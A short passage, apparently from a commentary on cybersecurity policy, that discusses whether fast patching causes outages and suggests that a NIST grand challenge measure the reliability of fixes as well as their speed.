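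He did not break down the outages by cause, so it is hard to judge how many came from patching. If he is right, even large, well-staffed companies are having trouble installing patches safely at the current pace. A hospital that sees an airline stop flying after an update has good reason to wait, even when officials urge it to hurry. The grand challenge could address this if NIST counted failed updates as well as measuring speed. The senators did ask it to measure how reliable fixes are, not only how fast they arrive.
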